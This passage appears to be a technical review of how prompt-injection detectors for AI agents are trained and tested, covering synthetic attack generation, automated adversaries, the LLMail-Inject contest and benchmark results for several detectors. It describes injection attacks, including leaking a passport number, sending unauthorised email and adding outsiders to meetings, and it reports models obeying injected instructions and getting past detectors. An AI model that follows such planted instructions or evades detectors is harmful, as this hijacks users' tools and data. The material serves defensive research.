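The closeness dimension comes from *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li et al., 2026), which generated injections to train language models to resist them. Injections close to the task are harder to recognise and teach the model a finer boundary, while distant ones add variety.

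Multiplying the numbers gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 9,600 combinations, but some can't occur. Suppose the calendar returns its five fields only as JSON or iCalendar, two structured text formats, and the document reader returns only plain text or HTML. Then only 12 of the 24 pairings of place and format are possible, which leaves 4,800 combinations. With ten examples of each, the training set would contain 48,000 attacks.

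A model can write that many, but people can't check them all. It makes sense to start with a small set that includes every possible pair of values, such as a German injection in a reply note or a fake system notice in HTML. For this table, 35 carefully chosen examples are enough. Someone can read them all in an afternoon and correct the generator's instructions before it writes the rest.

These counts overstate how varied the data is, because training on one goal in five languages still exposes a detector to only one goal. The table also leaves out any attack its author didn't think of. For example, it has no row for false tool descriptions, which *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) includes among the attacks it generated for 50 agent scenarios.

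Changing one property of an attack can accidentally change others. For example, if the generator turns an order to cancel a meeting into a false statement that the room is closed, the agent may move the meeting instead of cancelling it. To limit this, Chang and colleagues, who drew up the nine questions about attackers, give the generator the original case, its current labels, the labels they want and the definition of each label. They then label the new case again to check that it matches the labels they wanted.

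For example, the table might specify a polite request, written in German and placed in the description field of a JSON record, to add an outsider to a meeting on a related topic. The builder gives the generator a real invitation from a test account and a user request, such as finding a free hour for the budget review. The generator writes a note asking for an outside consultant to join the review. A program checks that the record is still valid JSON and that the note is in the right field. A second model checks the language and the goal, and confirms that the user's request doesn't authorise the change.

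The builder then runs the example on an agent without defences. Anthropic's advice to keep only attacks that work suits a specification under which only hijacked actions count as attacks. If attempts count too, a failed attempt is still a good example, as long as the agent read the text and the request in the text matches the label.

Each attack also needs a benign counterpart. The builder can leave the German note alone and change the user's request to "invite anyone the organiser's note asks for". The two examples then have identical tool output and differ only in whether the user authorised the note's instructions, so the detector can't tell them apart by the note's style.

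Training on a large and varied set of synthetic attacks can leave a model almost as vulnerable to one style of attack as it was before. *Know Thy Enemy* tested four small open models on indirect injections meant to change their behaviour. The models resisted 12.4% of the injections before training, 60.1% after training on varied synthetic examples, and 93.4% when those examples also included written reasoning about each instruction. Adding the reasoning made the most difference against an attack that leads gradually from the surrounding topic to the injected instruction. The models resisted this attack 11.6% of the time before training, 15.1% after training on the examples alone, and 87.7% with the reasoning added. These models were learning to resist attacks themselves, so the figures don't apply directly to a separate detector.

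### How simulated traffic gave attacks away

Network security researchers learned from two datasets how misleading synthetic data can be. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced them in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to compare intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. The laboratory simulated both the attacks and the normal traffic around them because real traffic contains private messages and passwords. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second dataset, which imitated a government site with hundreds of users and included more than 200 attacks of 58 types.

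In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) objected that the laboratory had published almost nothing to show that its normal traffic resembled real traffic. It had reported that words and word pairs occurred about as often in its simulated emails as in real ones, but gave few other details. McHugh warned that detectors developed on such data might give a false idea of how many attacks and false alarms to expect in practice.

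*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) showed how serious the problem was with a detector that should not have worked. It examined a single byte in the packet that opens each incoming connection. It recorded the values that byte took in attack-free training traffic, then raised an alarm at any new value. When the byte was the third part of the sender's address, the detector caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official evaluation had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

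The trick worked because all the attack-free traffic came from 29 outside addresses, so an attacker's address was usually new. By comparison, the computer science department's server at Mahoney and Chan's university had received connections from 24,924 addresses. Many attacks could also be recognized by a counter that limits how long a packet can travel. It was one lower in these attacks than in normal traffic, apparently because the laboratory had generated the two on different machines.

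The simulated traffic was also too clean. Real traffic contained misspelled commands, damaged packets and 807 different descriptions of the software making web requests, while the simulated traffic contained only five such descriptions. A detector that learns what is normal from the simulated traffic will raise far more false alarms on a real network.

Mahoney and Chan's remedy was to mix real traffic into both the training and the test data. Suppose a field takes *r*ₛ different values in the simulated traffic and *r*ᵣ in the real traffic. The number in the mixture, *r*ₘ, then has to satisfy

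max(*r*ₛ, *r*ᵣ) ≤ *r*ₘ ≤ *r*ₛ + *r*ᵣ

For the outside addresses, this puts *r*ₘ between 24,924 and 24,953, so the mixture is almost the same as real traffic in this respect. On mixed data, the detector that had caught 79 attacks caught none. LERAD, a serious detector, went from 87 detections to 30, but the share of its detections with a plausible explanation rose from 56% to 83%.

Mixing real and simulated traffic works only if the detector can't tell them apart. All the real traffic went to one server, for example, so for one detector Mahoney and Chan had to spread that traffic's destination addresses over the simulated machines. They also found 33 suspicious web requests in traffic they were treating as free of attacks.

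Mahoney and Chan themselves kept using the data despite these criticisms, because there was no comparable public alternative. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, noted that researchers had used it widely despite its well-known flaws.

If the benign examples are recorded sessions and a language model writes the attacks, the detector can learn to recognise the model's writing instead of the attacks. It is safer to insert the generated attacks into copies of real tool output, and to insert harmless text from the same generator into other copies. Several generators are better than one, because each has its own patterns of wording. Attacks written by people, even a few dozen, help show whether the detector has learned those patterns.

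The one-byte detector is also worth copying as a test of the data. Before training a large model, a builder can train deliberately crude classifiers that use only the length of the text, its first word or the time of the event. If one of them separates the attacks from the benign examples, the builder should find out why and fix the data.

### Trying synthetic training on text by people

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a check of this kind in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes flag conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. This task differs from detecting attacks, but all the original training data were synthetic and most of the test data came from people.

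When the team simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too heavily on certain words. The team then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a classifier that saw only which words a message contained, and used it to remove examples whose label could be guessed from words like "minor" or "trivial".

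On six outside datasets, five of them written by people, the probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. Synthetic training may not explain all of the misses, because the best general-purpose language model tested caught only 55%. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the scores may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4o, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

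Some telltale words remained after filtering. A probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on synthetic exchanges from Anthropic's pipeline and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges by human attackers whose work was not in the training data. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, harmful answers got through in about 1.4% of the exchanges. The attackers' wording was new to the probe, but they sought the same kinds of information that the constitution describes. Attacks on agents won't necessarily share a fixed subject, so a detector's results on synthetic attacks may carry over less well to real ones.

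A few real examples can make up part of the difference. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe by adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used. Even with 256 such examples, training on both real and synthetic data worked better than training on the real data alone.

When there are few real attacks to train on, it may still be better to keep most of the benign traffic than to discard it to make the two classes the same size. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found that, for spam and honesty detection with only a few positive examples, keeping many negative ones worked better on average than balancing the classes.

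## Train and test against a simulated adversary

A simulated adversary uses the result of each attempt against the detector to choose the next one. Over many attempts, the search moves towards attacks that the current detector misses, which are the examples a builder most needs. A generator that works from a specification doesn't use this feedback, so it writes the same attacks whether or not the detector already catches them.

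Repeated attempts help an attacker even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Suppose a detector has a 99% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from failures will usually need fewer attempts. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of examples doesn't show either effect.

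The builder has to decide what information the adversary starts with, how many attempts it gets and what feedback it gets after each one. The feedback might be only whether the attack worked, or might include the detector's score or a full trace. An attempt should count as a success only if the agent does what the attacker wanted and no alarm stops it, because if evading the detector were enough, the adversary could succeed by producing harmless text.

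### OpenAI's automated attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker it had built to target the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model trained with reinforcement learning, so it tried many attacks and training reinforced the behavior that led to success. OpenAI chose this method partly because an attack, such as getting the agent to make a bank transfer, can take many steps and show no sign of success or failure until late.

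The attacker can send a draft of an attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the planted text and returns a trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises and retests the draft, often several times, before submitting a final version. The trace can show where the agent stopped following the planted text, which a pass-or-fail result would not. OpenAI doesn't disclose the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has more to learn from than a criminal would.

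The attacker led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company also uses traces of the attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context and other safeguards, and it can feed techniques from real attacks into the same process.

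The traces are especially useful for building a detector because they can contain enough detail to label them under any definition of an attack.

OpenAI's post gives no figure for how much the update reduced successful attacks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI says the updated agent catches the email that had made it send the user's resignation, and asks the user how to proceed. But OpenAI had used that attack to strengthen the agent, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent handles new attacks. A more informative test would give the attacker the same number of attempts against the old and new versions and compare its success rates.

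### DataSentinel: training a detector as a game

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) trains its detector against a simulated adversary. The detector uses a known-answer check, in which a separate language model is told to repeat a random string and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being checked. The detector passes the text as clean if the model repeats the string, and raises an alarm if it doesn't, because the model has then probably followed an instruction in the text instead.

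In one example, the text was a sentence from a film review, and the model repeated the string. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to say whether a second review was positive or negative, the model answered "negative" and left out the string.

The check needs a model that is easy to hijack, because a robust model may repeat the string even when the text contains an attack. Liu and colleagues tested the check on two models that other researchers had trained to resist injections, and it missed 99% and 95% of attacks. About one in twenty of the missed attacks still worked when the same model was doing the user's task. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the checking model in their own detector to be more vulnerable.

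They set up the training as a minimax game, in which the attacker tries to maximise a quantity and the detector's training tries to minimise it. Let *K*(*x*) measure how far the checking model is from repeating the string after it reads text *x*, and let *T*(*x*) measure how far the agent's model is from giving the output the attacker wants. If *g* is the checking model, *x* is clean text and *x*′ is text containing an attack, the objective is

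min over *g* of { average of max over *x*′ of [ −*K*(*x*′) − α*T*(*x*′) ] + β × average of *K*(*x*) }

The attacker chooses *x*′ to make the expression in square brackets as large as possible. This means making both *K* and *T* small, so that the checking model repeats the string and the agent's model still does the attacker's task. Training the detector adjusts *g* to make *K* large for attacks, so that the string goes missing, and small for clean text, so that there are few false alarms. The weights α and β balance these aims, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

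Solving both sides at once is impractical, so the training alternates between them. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of 500 sample tasks as the attacker's task, and treat the other 499 as users' tasks.
2. Keep the checking model fixed, and search for a short piece of text that makes the attack work better when placed in front of the attacker's instruction. The same piece has to serve for all 499 tasks.
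3. Keep the attacks fixed, and train the checking model on them together with clean text.

Three rounds were enough. The training took about three hours on one graphics processor, at a cost of roughly 90 cents.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on seven language tasks, such as summarising text and spotting spam. It flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of attacks made with nine existing methods. They then designed new attacks, knowing everything about the detector except the secret string. The table shows the share of attacks missed in the hardest of these tests, in which a program optimised the whole text. The attacker's task was always to judge whether a review was positive or negative.

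| User's task | Untrained checking model | Trained on one fixed attack | Trained in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot duplicate sentences | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Correct grammar | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Detect hate speech | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Judge whether one sentence implies another | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Detect spam | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarise | 39% | 27% | 4% |
| Judge whether a review is positive | 93% | 96% | 87% |

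The game clearly helped, but the fixed attack in the middle column was the simplest one available, an instruction pasted after the clean text. So the table doesn't show that the game works better than training on a large and varied set of fixed attacks. The game also helped an ordinary classifier much less. After similar training, one still flagged 30% to 72% of clean texts, depending on the task.

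The last row shows a gap in what the check can detect. When the user and the attacker want the same kind of task done, the attacker can succeed with misleading data alone, without planting an instruction. The false claims in Zhang and colleagues' refund example work similarly.

Liu and colleagues also warn that the detector may flag harmless instructions. Their clean texts were mostly short items such as news sentences and text messages, whereas an email agent regularly reads requests from colleagues. The detector also doesn't receive the user's request as input, so it can't check which instructions the user has authorised. A builder would need to measure false alarms again on the agent's own traffic.

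### Fixed and adaptive attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how misleading a fixed test can be. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.0 model simulated conversations containing a user's passport number, followed by a request to summarise a calendar invitation. The invitation contained an attack meant to make the model copy the number into the event's description, where the attacker could read it.

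Shi and colleagues used three automated search methods to produce the attacks. For the fixed test, they ran the searches against a model with no defences, then tried the resulting attacks on the defended model. For the adaptive test, they ran the searches against the defended model. In both tests, they measured success on conversations that the searches had not used. An attack succeeded only if the model leaked the number and the detector missed it. The table shows the highest success rate among the three methods.

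| Detector | What it examines | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | How statistically unusual the retrieved text is | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | The retrieved text and the response, judged by the same model | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | The retrieved text and the response, judged by another model | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | The user's request and the response, judged by another model | 0.4% | 3.0% |

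The adaptive attacks succeeded more often against two of the detectors and less often against the other two. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without being harder to beat. A real attacker could use either kind of attack, so the higher success rate is the safer estimate. A builder who ran only the adaptive test on the retrieved data classifier would see a success rate of 14.8% and miss the attacks that succeed 68.2% of the time.

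The user instruction classifier held up best. Like the action detectors that Anthropic and Google use, it never reads the retrieved text. The test also made the attack easier for it to detect, because copying a passport number is unrelated to summarising an invitation. Shi and colleagues caution that their classifiers may do worse against attacks that chain several tool calls.

A defence's results can also change from one model to the next. On the smaller version of Gemini 1.5, self-reflection caught at least 91% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with no false alarms. That test used email instead of a calendar, so the comparison with Gemini 2.0 is loose, but the team often found that a defence's results on Gemini 1.5 contradicted its results on Gemini 2.0. The retrieved data classifier was unusable on Gemini 1.5, where it flagged 82% of benign email summaries from the smaller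 model and 31% from the larger one. Those emails were spam, which may have resembled the harmful content that the classifier's underlying model had learned to flag.

Shi and colleagues also tested Attention Tracker, which had done well at detecting successful attacks in Gupta and Tembey's comparison. On a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, it caught 66% of the attacks from one search method and none from another, at a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Lowering the threshold raised these detection rates to 87% and 69%, but the detector then flagged 10% of benign emails.

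The same adversary can supply training data. The team used three search methods to find a few successful attacks, had a language model rewrite them into thousands of varied ones, and trained Gemini 2.5 on these. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, the attacks' success rate fell from 92% for Gemini 2.0 to 18% for Gemini 2.5. But when the team ran a new search against Gemini 2.5, the best attack succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email test and 94.6% in the calendar test. The fixed set covered other tools, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the team says it would have overestimated the new model's robustness if it had tested only on the fixed set.

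The calendar attacks may have done so much better because the training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Training and testing also used the same search methods, so even these results don't show how the model would do against a different kind of attacker.

### People as adversaries: the LLMail-Inject contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the email-assistant contest that Hashmi and colleagues drew on. Microsoft researchers did most of the organising. Across two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 different attacks.

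Each submission was an email meant to make the assistant send a message to a particular address without the user's permission. Participants knew how the defences worked and could try as often as they liked. They couldn't see what the assistant wrote, but after each attempt they learned which stages the email had passed. Prizes and a public leaderboard gave them a reason to work on the harder levels.

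The contest used three detectors. The first was a commercial text classifier from Microsoft. The second, TaskTracker, is an activation probe that compares a model's internal state before and after it reads the emails. The third was a language model prompted to judge whether an email contained an injection. After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran the detectors on every first-phase attack that had triggered the email tool.

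| Detector | Teams that eventually beat it | Average attempts before a team's first success | Detection rate on replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60.4% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Language model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |

The first results column covers the contest's fourth level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. At that level, the message also had to reveal a figure from another email. The second column covers all levels in the first phase.

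The judge caught 99.4% of the replayed attacks, yet about a third of the teams that tried to beat it at the fourth level succeeded. Part of the difference is that teams could try repeatedly. Many of the replayed attacks also came from levels with a different defence, so they weren't written to get past the judge.

The average numbers of attempts exclude teams that never succeeded, and the other teams varied widely. For the judge, the standard deviation was 948, nearly twice the average, so some teams got through quickly while others needed thousands of attempts.

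Combining the defences made the contest much harder. Only 17% of teams beat all of them together at the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini. In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks, and nobody beat the full combination with GPT-4o-mini. Because they changed so much at once, it's unclear which change mattered most. The attacks also changed, and the original text classifier caught only 42.5% of the second-phase attacks that triggered the tool, down from 60.4% in the first phase.

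The contest's organisers have published the data and used it in several ways themselves:

- **Testing newer models.** Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on models that weren't in the contest. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5. On Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, they succeeded 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% on older benchmarks.
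- **Testing other kinds of agent.** The same attacks worked 37% of the time on a simple coding agent that used GPT-4o. Rewritten to delete calendar events, they worked 45% of the time.
- **Writing new attacks.** GPT-5.4 sorted the successful techniques into 12 families and wrote 500 new attacks from them. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

The roughly 29,000 different attacks that triggered the tool may be the most useful part of the data for training a detector, because each one worked on at least one model. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting the data by team and phase, so that near copies of one attack don't end up in both the training and the test data. All the attacks try to send a message to the same address, so a detector could also learn to recognise that address. A builder can avoid this by varying the address, and should add harmless emails that contain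 the same addresses.

### The dispute over adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke twelve published defences, including DataSentinel, by adapting its attacks to each one. DataSentinel's low miss rates therefore hold only for the adversaries that Liu and colleagues tried, and the same caution applies to any detector that has passed its builder's own tests.

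Defenders of detectors reply that a detector can be useful even if some attacks get past it. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that detectors are a useful but limited layer, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. In the email contest, successful teams needed more than five times as many attempts to beat the language model judge as to beat the text classifier.

Evading a detector may also make an attack less effective. In the contest's first phase, about 19% of the submissions that a detector caught would have triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of those that escaped detection. Part of this gap probably comes from submissions too mild to set off a detector or influence the assistant.

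How much protection this gives depends on how much effort each attempt takes. A program can make a few hundred attempts far more easily than a person can. Shi and colleagues estimate that producing a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10. A real attacker often has to deliver each attempt to someone's mailbox and may never learn why it failed. But an attacker who can buy the same product can practise on it in private, with better feedback. Builders should therefore report how many attempts an adversary needed and what feedback it had, along with the detection rate.

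Critics of this approach think security should depend mostly on the agent's design. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, who says automated attack-hunting can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". Eriksen wants much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) similarly says that choices about memory, tool permissions and delegation between agents can contain an attack or make it worse.

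*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) supports this view with an experiment on agents that use tools. Claude refused all 26 blatant injections and current versions of GPT-5.6 refused all 30, but earlier GPT models obeyed 18 of 36 and Gemini models obeyed 27 of 36. A company that changes models may therefore get a very different failure rate without changing its own code. Some models also declined a request that looked like ordinary business, but the system allowed all 26 attempts to carry it out because nothing in the interface prevented the action.

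No detector could have determined whether that request was legitimate, because a real user might have made it. Such cases may become more common. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people.

Relying on design makes the most sense where a simple rule can block the harm. If an email agent can send files only to addresses the user has typed or addresses in the company directory, an instruction to forward tax documents to a stranger fails even when every detector misses it. But that rule doesn't stop an email from making the agent put a false figure in a summary or send the wrong file to a colleague. A builder still needs a detector for attacks that use only permitted actions. The simulated adversary that tests this detector should be held to the same rules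 as the agent, so that it concentrates on attacks the design doesn't block.

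## Reuse older attack data

Builders can also train a detector on attacks that people wrote for other agents, and often for older models. The email contest and benchmarks such as AgentDojo and BIPIA have made hundreds of thousands of these injections public. How much they help depends on how closely new attacks resemble old ones. Antivirus researchers have long faced the same question about malicious software, and agent builders can borrow several of their tests.

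### Why signatures miss new malware

An antivirus signature is a pattern that matches a known malicious file. Analysts have to find and analyse a copy of the malware before they can write a signature for it, so the signature can't protect the first victims. Attackers can also evade a signature by changing the file, which polymorphic malware does automatically.

Zero-day attacks are especially hard to catch because they exploit software flaws that nobody has publicly disclosed. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) measured how long such attacks run unnoticed. The security company Symantec had recorded which programs people downloaded on 11 million computers, including programs not yet known to be malicious. Once a flaw became public and Symantec had identified files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras searched the older records for those files.

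They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days. These figures are rough because the records began only in 2008 and the method missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported, mostly because the malware was polymorphic.

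Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 attacks reached fewer than 1,000 computers. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, so examples became plentiful only once the flaws were public. An operator who keeps an agent's old tool outputs could search them in the same way whenever someone discovers a new kind of injection.

### What carries over between malware families

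A classifier can catch malware that has no signature if it learns features that many malicious files share. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers. These cover the sizes of its parts, how often each byte value occurs, whether it contains any of 76 kinds of text, and which errors occur when software tries to read its structure. Such errors are common in malware that was compressed or altered after it was built. Two malware families (groups of closely related programs) can share these traits even if no signature matches both.

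The files came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. New malware can evade every product at first, so Joyce and colleagues based their labels on later scans. They trained a standard classifier on files from 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. The classifier caught 94.48% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

They also tried the classifier on two harder groups of malware. The first came from 75 families absent from the training data. The second, which they call the challenge set, consists of files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first.

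| Malware in the test | Files | AUROC | PR AUC | PR AUC from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| New families | 2,709 | not given | 0.899 | 0.01 |
| Initially undetected files | 6,315 | 0.954 | 0.572 | 0.02 |

PR AUC is the area under a curve of precision against detection rate. It falls when malware becomes rarer, even if the classifier is equally good at telling malware from harmless files. All three tests used the same 303,000 harmless files but different amounts of malware, so part of the drop from 0.997 to 0.572 comes from the smaller proportion of malware. That doesn't explain the whole drop, because the AUROC, which doesn't depend on this proportion, fell too. The new families also had a much higher PR AUC than the challenge set, although they were even rarer.

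Malware that evades existing products therefore seems harder to catch than malware that is merely from a new family. The challenge files came from all 64 weeks, including the training weeks, so their age can't explain why they were hard to catch. For an agent detector, a few old injections that got past several defences may be more useful than many that any detector would catch.

### Testing a frozen detector

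Testers can find out how a detector handles future attacks by freezing it and testing it on attacks that appear later. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) reports such a test of 12 antivirus products. The testers stopped all updates on 3 March 2015, cut the products off from the internet, and exposed them to 1,463 malicious files that first appeared shortly afterwards. If a product didn't recognise a file, the testers ran the file to see whether the product would stop it because of its behaviour.

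The products' protection rates ranged from 47% to 99%. False alarms don't explain the differences. In a related test on harmless files, Bitdefender, which had the highest protection rate, raised 9 false alarms, while Avast, which had a protection rate of 67%, raised 77.

SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) covers a longer gap. It tested a machine-learning model, built by the security company Cylance in May 2015, against 45 threats that appeared 11 to 33 months later. The model stopped 43 of them and raised no clear false alarms on 50 popular applications and 50 websites. But the threats were five versions each of nine well-known families, and Cylance sponsored the test and chose the model.

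An agent builder can do the same by saving a dated copy of the detector and scoring it on attacks published later. Everything in the copy has to be older than those attacks. If the detector uses a language model, that includes the model's training data, which might otherwise contain the attacks.

### Splitting old data by date

If researchers know the dates of their examples, they can imitate a frozen test without waiting by training on older examples and testing on newer ones. Many have split their data at random instead. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed how much the choice of split matters by retesting two published detectors of Android malware, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

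The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| How the data were split | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware in the right order, but harmless apps from other periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

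A random split usually puts at least one member of each malware family in the training data, so the detector only has to recognise relatives of malware it was trained on. In the third row, the detector can partly rely on differences between old and new apps. For instance, the harmless apps might use Android functions that didn't exist when the malware was written.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

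1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. Attacks and benign examples come from the same periods.
3. The share of attacks in the test matches the share expected in use.

Breaking the third rule can hide how much a detector's performance declines over time. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even though the training apps were older than the test apps.

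They also propose a measure of how well a detector holds up, called area under time (AUT). If a detector scores *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₙ in successive months, then

AUT = [ (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2 ] / (*n* − 1)

For example, monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, while a deep-learning detector using the same features had 0.64. But Drebin did better for the first few months, so it might still suit a builder who can retrain often.

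Detectors become outdated faster for some file types than for others. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same work, found that changes over time were less pronounced for Windows programs and PDF files than for Android apps.

For attacks on language models, some of the best evidence concerns chat jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The dates are partly artificial, because about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are repeated samples of 76 prompts, chosen according to their changing popularity on a website. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. In the email contest, where attackers did try to evade detection, the text classifier caught a smaller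 share of the attacks in the second phase.

### How injections differ from malware

Attackers copy and vary injections that have worked before, as they do with malware, so a random split between training and test data can inflate a detector's score in both cases. But malware researchers have several advantages that agent builders lack.

Piet and colleagues note that most jailbreak datasets have no timestamps, whereas the malware dataset EMBER2024 contains 50,500 files for each week it covers. A builder who combines prompt injection datasets may know only when each one was published, which is a poor guide to when attackers started using a technique.

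Malware is also more constrained than an injection because it has to run. A malicious Windows program needs code that does the harm and a structure that Windows can load, and a classifier can learn patterns in both. An injection is free text, so an attacker can translate it, turn it into a polite request or hide it in a story, as long as some model still follows it.

A hijacked agent's tool call is the closest thing to code that must run. An attacker who wants a file sent to an outside address can phrase the request in many ways, but the agent still has to send the file. An action detector may therefore learn more lasting patterns from old attacks than a content detector does. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't apply to injections that only distort a summary.

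Labels are also harder to get for injections than for malware. Dozens of antivirus products eventually scan the same file, so Joyce and colleagues could label a file malicious once five unrelated products flagged it. There is no comparable service for injections, and whether a sentence is an injection can depend on what the user asked for.

Finally, Windows programs have the same basic format on every Windows computer, but each agent has its own tools. The same injection might reach one agent inside an email and another inside a product record full of brackets and field names. A detector trained on old attacks has to recognise them even when the surrounding text is new.

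### Fifteen detectors on replayed tool calls

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests how well existing detectors handle such changes. (This Liu is not the lead author of DataSentinel.) It covers 15 small detectors released between 2023 and 2026, and two general-purpose language models acting as judges. Each judge receives the user's request and one tool output, and decides whether the output contains text meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. The detectors normally receive only the tool output.

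AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran these calls with no attacker and no language model, which produced 339 benign outputs from 97 tasks. Liu then placed an attack at every point where AgentDojo allows one, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

This comparison fixed a problem with Liu's earlier attempt, which searched the outputs for the exact text of the attack. AgentDojo returns data in YAML, a structured text format that can split long passages across lines, so the search missed one type of attack entirely and labelled every output containing it as benign.

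τ-bench, the second agent benchmark, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and returns data as JSON. It has no attacks of its own, so Liu took 62 from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and added them to product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write. The third test used BIPIA's emails, tables and programming answers.

The table shows some of the results. False alarms are measured at each detector's default threshold, and a task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's benign outputs. The last three columns show the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

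| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
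| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
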